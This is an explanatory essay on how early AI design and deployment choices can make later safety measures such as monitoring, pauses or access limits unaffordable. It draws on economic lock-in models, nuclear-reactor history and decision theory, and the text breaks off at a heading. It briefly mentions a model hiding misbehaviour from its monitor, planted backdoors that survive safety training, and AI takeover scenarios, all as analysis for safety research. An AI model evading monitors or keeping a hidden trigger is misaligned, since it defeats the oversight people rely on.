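# How near-term AI decisions can make later safety measures unaffordable

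## What makes a safety measure affordable

AI developers and governments can lower the risk from AI systems by monitoring what models do, limiting who has access, guarding the models against theft, or pausing training. How much these measures cost depends partly on decisions people made earlier, usually for unrelated reasons, about how to design models, how to release them and how much to build on top of them.

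Code review is a small example. Software companies have long had a second engineer read each proposed change (a "pull request") before it enters the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set out to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that it met the target in the tenth month. The load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, so the company has no obvious reason to regret its choice. But if its managers decide next year that a person must read every change with care, they will have to pay for roughly twice as much reading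 as before. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure on reviewers across many organisations. One company, StrongDM, now instructs its coding agents that humans must not review the code.

A decision about AI can do more good than harm today and still lead to a point where the safety measures needed later cost more than anyone will pay, or no longer work.

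### Cost, budget and effect

A *mitigation* is a measure that lowers the risk from an AI system. Its *safety tax* is the extra money and computing power it requires, and the speed or capability the system loses, compared with doing without it. The older name is "alignment tax", and the reference entry *Alignment Tax* includes money, developer time, extra computing power and lost performance in it. At the lowest tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. At the highest, making the system safe eliminates all of its performance.

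Machine-learning researchers often define the cost of safety more narrowly. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the usefulness that a model loses on harmless queries, and notes that earlier work used "safety tax" only for lost reasoning ability. Young (2026) says in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* that the idea, though popular, had no mathematical definition. Narrow measures suit experiments, but they miss most of the cost of a pause or a security programme, since neither needs to change a model's answers.

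The *safety budget* is the most that a developer or government is willing or able to give up for safety. A company may be willing to test for three more months but unable to survive the delay.

A mitigation is *affordable* when it works well enough to be worth having and its safety tax fits within the safety budget. With $E$ for its effect, $E_{\min}$ for the least effect that would justify having it, $T$ for the tax and $B$ for the budget, the condition is

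$$E \ge E_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad T \le B.$$

There are three ways to lose a mitigation. Its cost can rise, the budget for it can shrink, or its effect can fade, even if only because the danger has outgrown it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring a model takes 5% of a developer's computing power and the developer will allot up to 8%. Monitoring would exceed the budget if a new model design doubled its cost to 10%, or if a rival caught up and the developer, alarmed, cut the budget to 4%. If the model learned to hide its misbehaviour from the monitor, monitoring would become worthless even though its cost and budget hadn't changed.

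Small changes can also combine to make a safety measure unaffordable. If the cost of monitoring rises to 6.5% and the budget falls to 6%, monitoring no longer fits the budget, though it would have after either change alone. Managers who approve such changes one at a time will not see which one made monitoring unaffordable. An earlier decision *forecloses* a mitigation if it makes the mitigation unaffordable or ineffective, whether or not anyone intended that result.

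The tax also changes as AI systems become more capable. *Safety tax functions*, an essay that plots the required tax against capability, distinguishes once-and-done problems from ongoing ones. Engineers found error-correcting codes, for example, and have applied them with little effort ever since, whereas computer security is ongoing because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. The essay predicts that the tax for a typical technology will peak and then settle at a lower long-run level. If that is right, a budget that covers only the average will fall short at the peak.

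Few studies have measured how the tax grows. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to hold one risk at a fixed safety target as $aN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the model's size or capability, and compares it with a budget that grows in proportion to $N$. As $N$ increases, safety's share of the budget shrinks if $\alpha$ is below 1 and grows without limit if $\alpha$ is above 1. For small classifiers under adversarial attack, Canale estimates the exponent at 0.60. A model ten times as large would then need about four times the defensive computing power, so the share would fall by 60%. With an exponent of 1.15, which Canale uses only as an illustration, the same growth would multiply the effort by 14 and raise the share by about 40%.

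In a pilot on open models of up to 72 billion parameters, the exponents for untruthful answers and risky stated dispositions were also below 1. The exponent for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was estimated at 0.89 but remained undetermined. The exponent for a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, was also undetermined. A few hundred examples removed the backdoor when the trainer knew the trigger, but at four of five model sizes it survived safety training that did not target it. This is a single-author preprint, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The low estimates may not hold for larger models, because Canale proves that fits on small models underestimate the exponent for large ones if a burden mixes several power laws. Canale also proves that in the long run the fastest-growing risk a developer corrects determines the burden, regardless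 of the average.

### How developers choose what to pay for

A developer may not adopt a safety measure even if it is affordable. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a simple account of the choice. (Redwood is a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems safe even when nobody can be sure of their motives.) A developer will sacrifice only so much of a deployment's usefulness for safety, so it picks the measures that add the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can improve the technology, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety, or get the developer to sacrifice more. In the extreme case, the developer would have to hold back a model whose risks it cannot mitigate.

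Redwood describes two such situations. One is the *rushed reasonable developer*, who fully shares the concern about risk but works under constraints. For example, a competitor might be a year behind, and the developer believes it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. The developer weighs the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe against the risk that somebody else's does, and it judges a mitigation by how much speed it would lose. One measure might slow all its work by 20%.

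The other situation is *limited political will*. The developer cares much less about safety, but people who do care have some leverage over the developer, such as valuable employees who could quit. In the simplest version, the developer agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost and the employees choose which ones. They choose those with the best ratio of safety to cost, so the model still applies.

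*Ten people on the inside* considers how small that budget might be. The essay imagines ten worried staff at a company that pays lip service to the problem, and gives them perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. Their measures must also avoid complicating their colleagues' work, or the colleagues will roll them back. Commenters with industry experience found this optimistic. One would start from 1%, the group's share of the research staff, and go down to about 0.3%. The same commenter thought that almost no useful measure would leave everyone else's workflow unchanged. These figures are guesses, but the difference matters because a monitoring system that needs 2% of computing power would fit within the essay's figure and exceed the commenter's range by a factor of two to seven.

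The model does not hold when outside pressure decides which measures a developer takes. A company that answers to regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will look for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may have little to do with risk. External assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience. Legislators have to choose countermeasures in advance, prefer ones that outsiders can verify, and contend with company lobbyists. A law capping the yearly risk of catastrophe at some percentage would restore the efficient trade, since companies would then look for the cheapest ways to actually reduce risk. Redwood thinks such a law is implausible because it expects the true risk to be so high that regulators who believed the figure would demand far more drastic action.

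In these cases, each measure has its own budget rather than sharing a general safety budget that could be enlarged. That budget depends on how easy the demand is to explain, who supports it and whether anyone can check compliance. Redwood suspects that such cases may matter more than those with a single shared budget. This doesn't refute the condition above, but it makes $B$ a separate number for each mitigation. An effective measure that requires few resources can still have a budget close to zero if nobody outside the company understands it.

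Redwood argues that capability research increases a developer's safety budget. If each further unit of progress is worth less to a developer than the last, a stronger developer loses less by diverting effort to safety. Redwood adds that the effect is weaker in practice because advances leak to other companies through products, new hires, gossip and hacking.

That caveat is important. In the economic model of *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, an actor with an overwhelming competitive advantage can spend more on safety, and evenly matched rivals spend less. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes rough planning notes for a responsible company in the lead. In that plan, the company uses up a lead of one to twelve months, mostly on a pause before it hands control of further development to its AI systems. In both, a developer can do more for safety when it is further ahead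 of its nearest competitor. An advance that everyone copies within weeks doesn't extend that lead, so Redwood's claim holds much better for a lead than for progress in general. The size of the tax still matters when a developer is ahead. According to the roadmap notes, if a safety method stays expensive, rivals who are racing hard will probably decline to use it even when the leader gives it away.

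### Concentrating the tax

All this assumes that a developer pays the tax on everything its systems do. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes paying it only where a catastrophe could start. If a share $f$ of actions gets treatment that costs $k$ times the normal amount, and actions otherwise cost about the same, the total cost rises by a fraction $f(k-1)$. Spending a hundred times the normal amount on 0.1% of actions therefore adds about 10%. The money could buy heavier monitoring or a different, more thoroughly vetted model.

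Developers can find the critical actions in two ways. They can learn to recognise them (work on a frontier model is an obvious candidate), or they can design their processes so that dangerous work happens in only a few places. Companies do something similar when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and have everyone else file a request.

The AI developer Anthropic screens conversations with its models for attempts to get help with weapons. Its first screening system raised computing costs by 23.7%. The system described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a version of which is already in production, adds only about 1%. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes very little computation, checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. The new system also refuses fewer harmless requests than its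 predecessor. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that safety measures can become less expensive over time. A law requiring the first design would have kept the added cost more than twenty times higher than necessary.

The total cost depends heavily on $f$, however. At 1% of actions instead of 0.1%, the same treatment adds 99% and nearly doubles the cost. A cheap screen that saves money by missing dangerous cases fails at its purpose. The share of critical actions also depends on earlier design choices. A company that gives every AI agent broad access to its systems for convenience turns many ordinary actions into critical ones. Some programmers now argue that humans should review only selected concerns in AI-written code, which is the same selective approach on a smaller scale. It works as long as someone has kept those concerns in a part of the code that a person can still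 read.

### Costly and impossible reversals

Economists use the term *path dependence* when later options and their costs depend on earlier choices, not just on current conditions. Railway gauge is a standard example. George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle. Puffert's *Path dependence* recounts that engineers mostly came to favour a broader gauge, yet over half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's. Track and wheels must match, so a railway that converts alone can no longer exchange trains with its neighbours. Changing gauge therefore involves the trouble of persuading other railways to convert, as well as the expense of conversion. *Lock-in* is strong path dependence, in which leaving the present course is very costly or very unlikely. One common cause is increasing returns, where a choice becomes more attractive as more people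 make it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate will avoid or repair it, unless the repair costs more than it gains, in which case leaving things as they are is efficient. Puffert replies that people typically lacked that foresight in the cases that interest economists. Both points apply to AI safety. If restoring a safeguard costs more than it is worth, leaving it out is the right decision at that moment. But the outcome can still be worse than one that would have cost little a few years earlier, if anyone had foreseen the problem.

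It also matters whether a reversal is expensive or impossible. The software company with the overloaded reviewers could hire more of them or merge fewer changes. Both options are expensive, and the company has no reason to choose either today, but it might quickly find the money after a serious failure, or a better tool might lower the price. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies that strangers have already downloaded, no matter how much it spends.

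## How early choices become hard to reverse

Reversing a choice can get more expensive for years before it becomes impossible. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how this happens when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. His analysis appeared in the IIASA working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and later in a journal as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

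### Arthur's adoption model

Two technologies, X and Y, do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and half prefer X while half prefer Y. Each must choose on arrival and keeps whatever they choose. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

An adopter's payoff from a technology has two parts. One depends on taste and doesn't change. The other grows with the number of people who have already adopted the technology, since use leads to better versions and more people who know how to work with it. Let $g$ be the gap between what adopters get from their favourite and from the alternative when nobody has adopted either. Let $r$ be the amount that each earlier adopter adds, and let $d$ be Y's lead over X in number of adopters. Someone who prefers X will nevertheless choose Y once

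$$rd > g, \quad \text{that is, once} \quad d > \frac{g}{r}.$$

Suppose a person who prefers X would get 30 from X and 20 from Y if no one had adopted either, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.5 to what it offers. After 20 people have adopted X and 40 have adopted Y, this person would get 40 from either. Lock-in therefore begins once Y's lead passes 20, which is the initial gap of 10 divided by 0.5. Beyond that point, even people who prefer X choose Y, and each of them adds to Y's lead.

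Until lock-in, the lead rises and falls at random, like a running count of heads against tails. It will eventually reach 20 in one direction or the other, on average after roughly 400 adoptions (the square of the threshold). If each adopter added 1 instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 10 and lock-in would come after roughly 100 adoptions on average. So when returns are twice as strong, people have about a quarter as many adoptions in which to learn which technology is better.

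An observer who knew everyone's tastes and payoffs, but not the order in which people would arrive, could predict only the odds of each outcome, which are even in this example. If the people who prefer Y cared twice as much, with a gap of 20, X would need a lead of 40 to win them over and would take the market only a third of the time.

After lock-in, anyone who wants X back has to pay people to choose it. When Y leads by 60, a person who prefers X needs a subsidy of $rd - g$, or 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20, and a person who prefers Y needs $rd + g$, or 40. Paying only the people who prefer X would hold the lead at around 60, because the other half would keep choosing Y. To bring the lead back down to 20, where people who prefer X no longer need a subsidy, a government would have to pay everyone who arrives.

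| Y's lead | Subsidy for someone who prefers X | Subsidy for someone who prefers Y | Expected total to bring the lead back to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 25 | about 130 |
| 40 | 10 | 30 | about 305 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | about 810 |

The total rises sixfold as the lead grows from 30 to 60. Spending 810 gives only a second chance, because the lead could climb back above 20 the next week.

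If X is the safer technology, the subsidy is also its safety tax, because it equals what an adopter gives up by not choosing Y. A company that prefers X and has a safety budget of 8 could afford X until Y's lead exceeded 36. Beyond that, the company would have to drop X, even though X would be no worse than before and the company would care just as much about safety.

Arthur concluded that if a government wants to keep two such technologies alive, a small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind won't revive it, and a large one will drive out the other. He also considered giving the first users of an undeveloped technology a right to compensation from later users. But later users would get around a right that covered only one narrow version, and a right that covered the whole technology would discourage other people from exploring it.

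The model depends on returns that keep growing with adoption. If they level off, both technologies can survive. If they fall, as they do for hydroelectric power once engineers have used the best dam sites, newcomers choose whichever technology is behind and the market splits predictably. The model also leaves out owners and people who can wait or plan ahead, and its critics focused on those omissions.

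### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away its heat, and most designs also need a moderator to slow neutrons to the speed that best sustains the chain reaction. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen, or graphite cooled by gas. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* recounts that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Light-water reactors took over instead, and Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used Arthur's model to explain why.

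Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's programme to build a submarine reactor, chose light water before all the studies were complete. It may have been a good choice for submarines, but nobody knew whether it would suit power stations. Studies summarised in 1954 estimated the cost of electricity from two light-water designs at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour. The estimate was 6.5 for a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, and 10.3 for a reactor with sodium coolant and a graphite moderator. The engineer who compiled these figures warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might lie within the margin of error.

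The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw US nuclear development, wanted more research before anyone built a civilian plant. Political leaders overruled it, and the country's first large civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used a light-water reactor. According to Puffert's summary of Cowan's argument, those leaders cared more about showing the world a peaceful use of nuclear technology during the Cold War than about finding the most efficient design.

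By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Its main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. Cowan cites an estimate that the experience of completing a first plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12%, and that completing a second lowered it by another 4%. These savings correspond to $r$ in Arthur's model, and in this industry the first adopter contributed the most to them.

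Utilities then expected more of nuclear power than experience supported. In 1963 General Electric offered a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price and promised electricity at 4 mills, 60% below the figure the Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that both manufacturers lost heavily on their fixed-price plants, and that the low prices led many utilities to underestimate what a nuclear plant costs. The actual costs of the earliest commercial plants became known only after utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

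European decisions added to the momentum behind light-water reactors. The American government subsidised only reactor types that had been tested in the United States, which excluded France's gas-graphite design. Although neither side had much operating experience, American utilities took the Europeans' willingness to give up that design as a sign that light water was good, and the resulting American orders reassured the Europeans.

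It is less clear whether the world ended up with the wrong reactor. Cowan writes that light water is considered inferior, and the operating records he used favoured heavy water. But those records don't account for differences in regulation, and light-water plants in Belgium and Sweden ran extremely well. Naval work had also given light water a large head start by the time a civilian market emerged, and no rival ever received comparable development, so nobody knows how one would have performed.

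The case is relevant here because of its effect on safety. Issues in Science and Technology's *Unlocking Clean Energy* describes the prevalence of light-water reactors as a nearly insurmountable barrier to newer designs that could be safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) adds regulation to the commercial reasons the design persisted. Regulators used to one kind of reactor need time and money to learn to judge another, and the first company to propose a new design bears much of that cost. The safety advantage of the alternatives is still partly an engineering forecast, but accidents apparently did not make a safer design attainable, even though they might be expected to increase safety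 budgets.

### The objection that people repair bad outcomes

In a variant of his model, Arthur assumed that everyone has the same tastes. Technology X is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology Y is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. If everyone adopted Y, it would be worth as much after 30 adoptions as X would be after the same number, and after 90 it would be worth 31, compared with 19 for X. But the first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses X, and so does everyone after. Each person chooses sensibly, but later adopters get less than they would have if everyone had chosen Y.

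Liebowitz and Margolis, the economists who expect people to repair a bad outcome whenever the repair is worth its cost, thought this unlikely to happen in a real market. If Y has an owner who can foresee its future value, the owner can sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the loss later. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they separated three claims that economists had been running together:

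- *First-degree* path dependence means that history decided the outcome but nobody is worse off for it. It makes no difference which side of the road a country chooses, provided that everyone drives on the same side.
- *Second-degree* path dependence means that the outcome looks poor in hindsight, but people could not have known better when they chose, or changing course now would cost more than it gains.
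- *Third-degree* path dependence means that people could have had a better outcome at a cost worth paying, knew it, and still failed to get it.

Only third-degree path dependence would mean that markets make errors someone could profitably correct. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that this form rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions", and they found no proven example.

The best-known example that Liebowitz and Margolis disputed was the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that offices had. The Dvorak layout of the 1930s never caught on, though experiments seemed to show it was much faster (Arthur mentions a reported 35%). Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind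 such claims were dubious. The ergonomic studies they preferred gave Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6% at most, too little to cover the cost of retraining. Another specialist puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%.

Puffert concludes that David's critics were right about retraining typists, which appears not to be worth its cost. But they did not answer David's account of how QWERTY became the standard. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards but gave no evidence that any had done so in the years that mattered. David had not explicitly claimed that switching would be worth the cost. He was largely explaining how the standard arose, while his critics were largely asking whether anyone should now replace it.

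British coal wagons are a harder case for the critics. British railways kept using small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. According to research that Puffert describes, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society as a whole. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulation required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners high compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. They were replaced quickly, but only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that changing the property rights might have cost more than it gained, and nobody has estimated that cost. Still, the allocation of rights kept society from a large and fairly visible gain for decades.

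The objection has some force for AI safety. An unsafe design is not necessarily a mistake just because it came first. The objection also gives a reason to look for someone who would profit from fixing the design. The owner of a technology that will eventually be more productive can subsidize early customers and recover the money later. The owner of a safer technology can do the same only if later customers will pay for safety, and they may not if most of the harm would fall on other people. Bad lock-in is therefore more likely for safety features than for keyboards or video recorders.

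Most of the cases in this report would count as second-degree path dependence, which Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider a market failure. These cases are still worth studying before a choice is made, when better information could still change it.

### Why politics corrects itself more slowly

In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) repeated that claims of lock-in to inferior options lack empirical support in private markets, but conceded that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that political institutions are more prone to lock-in than markets, and that lock-in is harder to escape in politics.

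Pierson gave several reasons why politics lacks the corrections that markets have. A company that makes a bad choice loses customers to its rivals and sees the loss in its accounts. A government department rarely has rivals, and its results are hard to measure, so people can disagree for decades about whether a policy works. Politicians also have short time horizons. A reform that costs money this year and brings benefits in fifteen years will mostly help their successors. And people often make institutions hard to change on purpose, either to constrain opponents who may win the next election or to get others to trust their promises. A constitution that requires a two-thirds majority for amendment allows a minority of just over a third to keep a rule that everyone else wants to drop.

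Pierson also explained why an early political advantage tends to grow. Joining a party or campaign usually achieves something only if many others join too, so people tend to join the one that looks likely to succeed. Laws bind everyone, including those who opposed them, and people then plan careers and businesses around them. Dissatisfied citizens can't simply switch to something else, as customers can, and usually have to persuade a majority or emigrate. Officeholders can also use their power to change the rules in their favour. In Arthur's terms, this would be as if $r$ rose for whichever technology was ahead.

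Organisations are similarly hard to change, even when nobody defends the old arrangement. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, pointed out that people in an organisation can act together without central direction because they have learned from experience what to expect of each other. He also compared an organisation's communication channels and codes to long-lived machinery. If an agency has spent ten years teaching its staff and the companies it supervises to use one set of reports, switching to a new set would make much of that training worthless, even if the new reports were better.

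Resistance to change can protect a good safety law, because the next government can't easily repeal it during a race with a rival country, but it also protects a law that requires an obsolete safeguard. Political lock-in can end suddenly. The British wagon system lasted through decades of complaint and then disappeared soon after Parliament changed who owned the wagons. Climate researchers use the term *carbon lock-in* when physical equipment and political institutions make each other harder to replace.

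### When reversal becomes impossible

In all of these examples, somebody with enough money or votes could still change course. To say when that stops being true, we need a definition of lock-in that does not depend on price. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give one in *AGI and Lock-in*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.) They call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

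Arthur's model shows what this means in numbers. When neither technology leads, Y has a 50% chance of taking the market. At a lead of 10 its chance is about 75%, and shortly after 20 it is 100%. The odds shift a little with each adoption, sometimes back towards even, so it is somewhat arbitrary to name the moment at which the uncertainty became small enough to count as lock-in. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses the definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and agrees that no bright line separates lock-in from other path dependence. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

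He prefers this definition to one based on whether escape is possible. A dictator who could restore elections but never will has locked in the regime as firmly as one who couldn't. The definition also covers outcomes that keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change greatly over the next thousand years, but which country had won could still affect the future.

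MacAskill was answering the objection that the effects of choices made now eventually *wash out*, meaning that later events outweigh them until the world is much as it would have been anyway. For example, empires fall and children reject their parents' beliefs. On this view, human extinction is the only major exception, because an extinct species doesn't come back.

The objection is about very long periods, but most decisions about AI safety depend on what happens over shorter ones. If a choice about how to build AI systems removes a safeguard that people need within ten years, it hardly helps that the effects of that choice would have faded within two hundred. But some decisions about AI might last far longer than any past decision, and the objection matters for those.

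MacAskill replies first that extinction is less exceptional than it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then partly determine who lives here, and someone who thought all civilisations equally good might value preventing it, for example, 75% less than before. A takeover by AI would also probably leave a civilisation behind, one of AI systems. Anyone who calls that a long-term disaster must already believe that some civilisations are better than others and that present choices affect which one we get.

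His second reply is that the past may be a poor guide, since something can move unpredictably and then stop, as a roulette ball does. Societies have kept changing for identifiable reasons, and advanced AI could remove several of those reasons.

Rulers die, and so far none has been able to make sure that successors keep to the plan. An AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. In MacAskill's account, whoever holds power would train an AGI with the goal of enforcing the constitution and give it control over the army and police, or build the robots and AI systems used by the army and police to obey the constitution directly. They would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident could destroy it. As later systems learned and changed, they would reload the original to check that the newer ones still had the same goal. Consulting the original would be like asking the framers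 of the American constitution to settle each dispute in person. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty this way if each could verify how the other's systems would behave.

Rulers might also live indefinitely, as digital copies or through advances in medicine. A society that designs its own members could give them the values of the present generation. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief they want to keep. MacAskill says that a dictatorship of this kind would have little need for secret police because its citizens would sincerely support it.

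Upheavals from outside could also become rarer. The powerful have often lost their position because of new inventions, but a society that had invented nearly everything would have few such surprises left. A government with no foreign rivals would face no pressure to compete. And if defence became much easier than attack, whoever first held a territory could keep it. MacAskill thinks this might apply to whole star systems. If so, how they were first divided could matter indefinitely.

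He doesn't claim that any of this is certain. He expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, which he measures as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover, but this is a personal estimate of something nobody has measured. The enforcement mechanism also requires giving an AGI a precise, lasting goal and confirming that the AGI has kept it, which no developer can yet do reliably. If that problem stays unsolved, a ruler who tried to use the mechanism could lose control of the system, perhaps irreversibly.

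MacAskill adds that a world government able to secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

Whether a government can hold power indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, which lasts ten years, and each later period lasts twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or a little over 10,000 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each period, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

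Opponents can affect whether early choices become hard to reverse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two well-known scenarios of humanity gradually losing control to AI for including only feedbacks that make the danger worse. People who see their influence slipping away tend to organise and resist. He lists lock-in among the social forces at work, alongside mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, and expects the course of AI to branch and sometimes reverse. He uses historical analogies to suggest possibilities, and they don't show how strong the resistance would be. But if a government provoked more resistance each time it extended its power, its risk of falling might stay at 10% or rise.

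## Weighing a choice that pays now and closes off later ones

Many choices that are hard to reverse are still worth making. People often defend them by showing that they are *net positive*, meaning that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. But this only shows that a choice is better than doing nothing. If a developer could get most of the same benefit while keeping the ability to change course, it has to compare the two options.

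### A worked example

Suppose a developer can choose between an irreversible and a reversible design for a product. The numbers in this example are invented, and they count benefits and harms to everyone. The irreversible design yields 10 now. The reversible one yields 7, perhaps because it runs more slowly at first. Each yields another 10 later. There is a 20% chance that a suspected danger is real, and everybody will know whether it is by the later period. If it is real, it subtracts 30 from the total unless the developer mitigates it. Mitigation subtracts 5 with the reversible design and 40 with the irreversible one.

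Nobody would spend 40 to prevent a loss of 30, so a developer with the irreversible design would have to live with the danger. The expected value of that design is

$$10 + 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 14.$$

A developer with the reversible design can wait to see whether the danger is real and pay for mitigation only if it is:

$$7 + 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 16.$$

The irreversible design is net positive by a wide margin, and would remain so at any probability of danger below 67%. But it is the worse choice at any probability above 12%. Between those two figures, a developer who asks only whether a design is net positive will choose the wrong one. Similarly, an estimate that publishing a model's weights would do more good than harm isn't enough to decide whether to publish them.

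The comparison depends on fewer numbers than it seems to. Let $s$ be what the reversible design gives up now, $p$ the probability of danger, $D$ the damage, and $m$ and $M$ the costs of mitigation with the reversible and irreversible designs. If the danger is real, the irreversible design loses $D$ or $M$, whichever is smaller, and the reversible one loses only $m$. The reversible design is therefore better when

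$$p\,[\min(D, M) - m] > s.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 25 = 5 and the right side is 3. The later benefit of 10 is on neither side because both designs provide it. If it were 1,000, the irreversible design would look very good on its own but would still be the worse of the two.

The formula assumes that the developer will pay for any mitigation worth its cost. Suppose the danger would cost 300 instead of 30. Mitigation at 40 would then be worth buying, and the reversible design would be better at any probability above about 9%. But a developer with a safety budget of 8 would not pay 40, so it would suffer the full 300, and the reversible design would be better for it at any probability above about 1%. Someone who expects tight safety budgets therefore has more reason to keep mitigation cheap today.

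### What learning is worth

The reversible design is better in the example only because the developer learns whether the danger is real before deciding whether to mitigate. Without that information, always mitigating would give 7 + 10 − 5 = 12 and never mitigating would give 7 + 10 − 6 = 11, both less than the 14 from the irreversible design.

Learning raises the value of the reversible design from 12 to 16. Economists call this gain of 4 the *quasi-option value*, the expected gain from later information if the choice has been kept open.

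| Probability of danger | Irreversible design | Reversible design, with learning | Reversible design, without learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5 | 16.75 | 15.5 | 1.25 |
| 12% | 16.4 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 3 |
| 20% | 14 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 40% | 8 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 67% | 0 | 13.7 | 12 | 1.7 |

Without learning, the irreversible design would be the better choice up to a danger probability of about 27%. Learning lowers that threshold to 12%. The quasi-option value is highest at about 17%, where a developer choosing without learning would be indifferent between mitigating and not mitigating. It is low when the danger is very likely or very unlikely, because the developer already has a good idea of what to do.

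Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced quasi-option value for decisions about developing wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, using the example of a ring road around Paris whose route would destroy public forest. Planners usually replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and compared the totals. Henry proved that this method leads them to make irreversible decisions too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that the practice may seem irrational but says that generations of analysts, himself included, followed it.

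The error comes from averaging too early. Let $x$ be the later choice, $\theta$ the unknown fact and $v$ the resulting value. Then

$$\text{quasi-option value} = E\big[\max_x v(x, \theta)\big] - \max_x E\big[v(x, \theta)\big].$$

The first term is the average value of choosing the best action in each situation, which in the example is 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 12 = 16. The second term is the highest average value available from using the same action in every situation, which is 12. The first is never smaller, because a person who learns the facts can still do what they would have done without them.

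*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual of cost-benefit analysis, works through a case like Arrow and Fisher's. A government can turn a forest into farmland now, protect it forever, or protect it for one period and then decide. Farming the forest from the second period yields 140 in either case. Keeping it yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable, perhaps because of its genetic information, and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. A government that waits can get 320 by keeping a valuable forest or 140 by farming an ordinary one, so waiting is better than promising to protect the forest forever. With the chapter's figures, waiting is also better than clearing the forest at once.

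These results hold even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk, because the calculations use plain expected values. The argument is therefore narrower than a general appeal to precaution, but also harder to dismiss as timid.

### Real options

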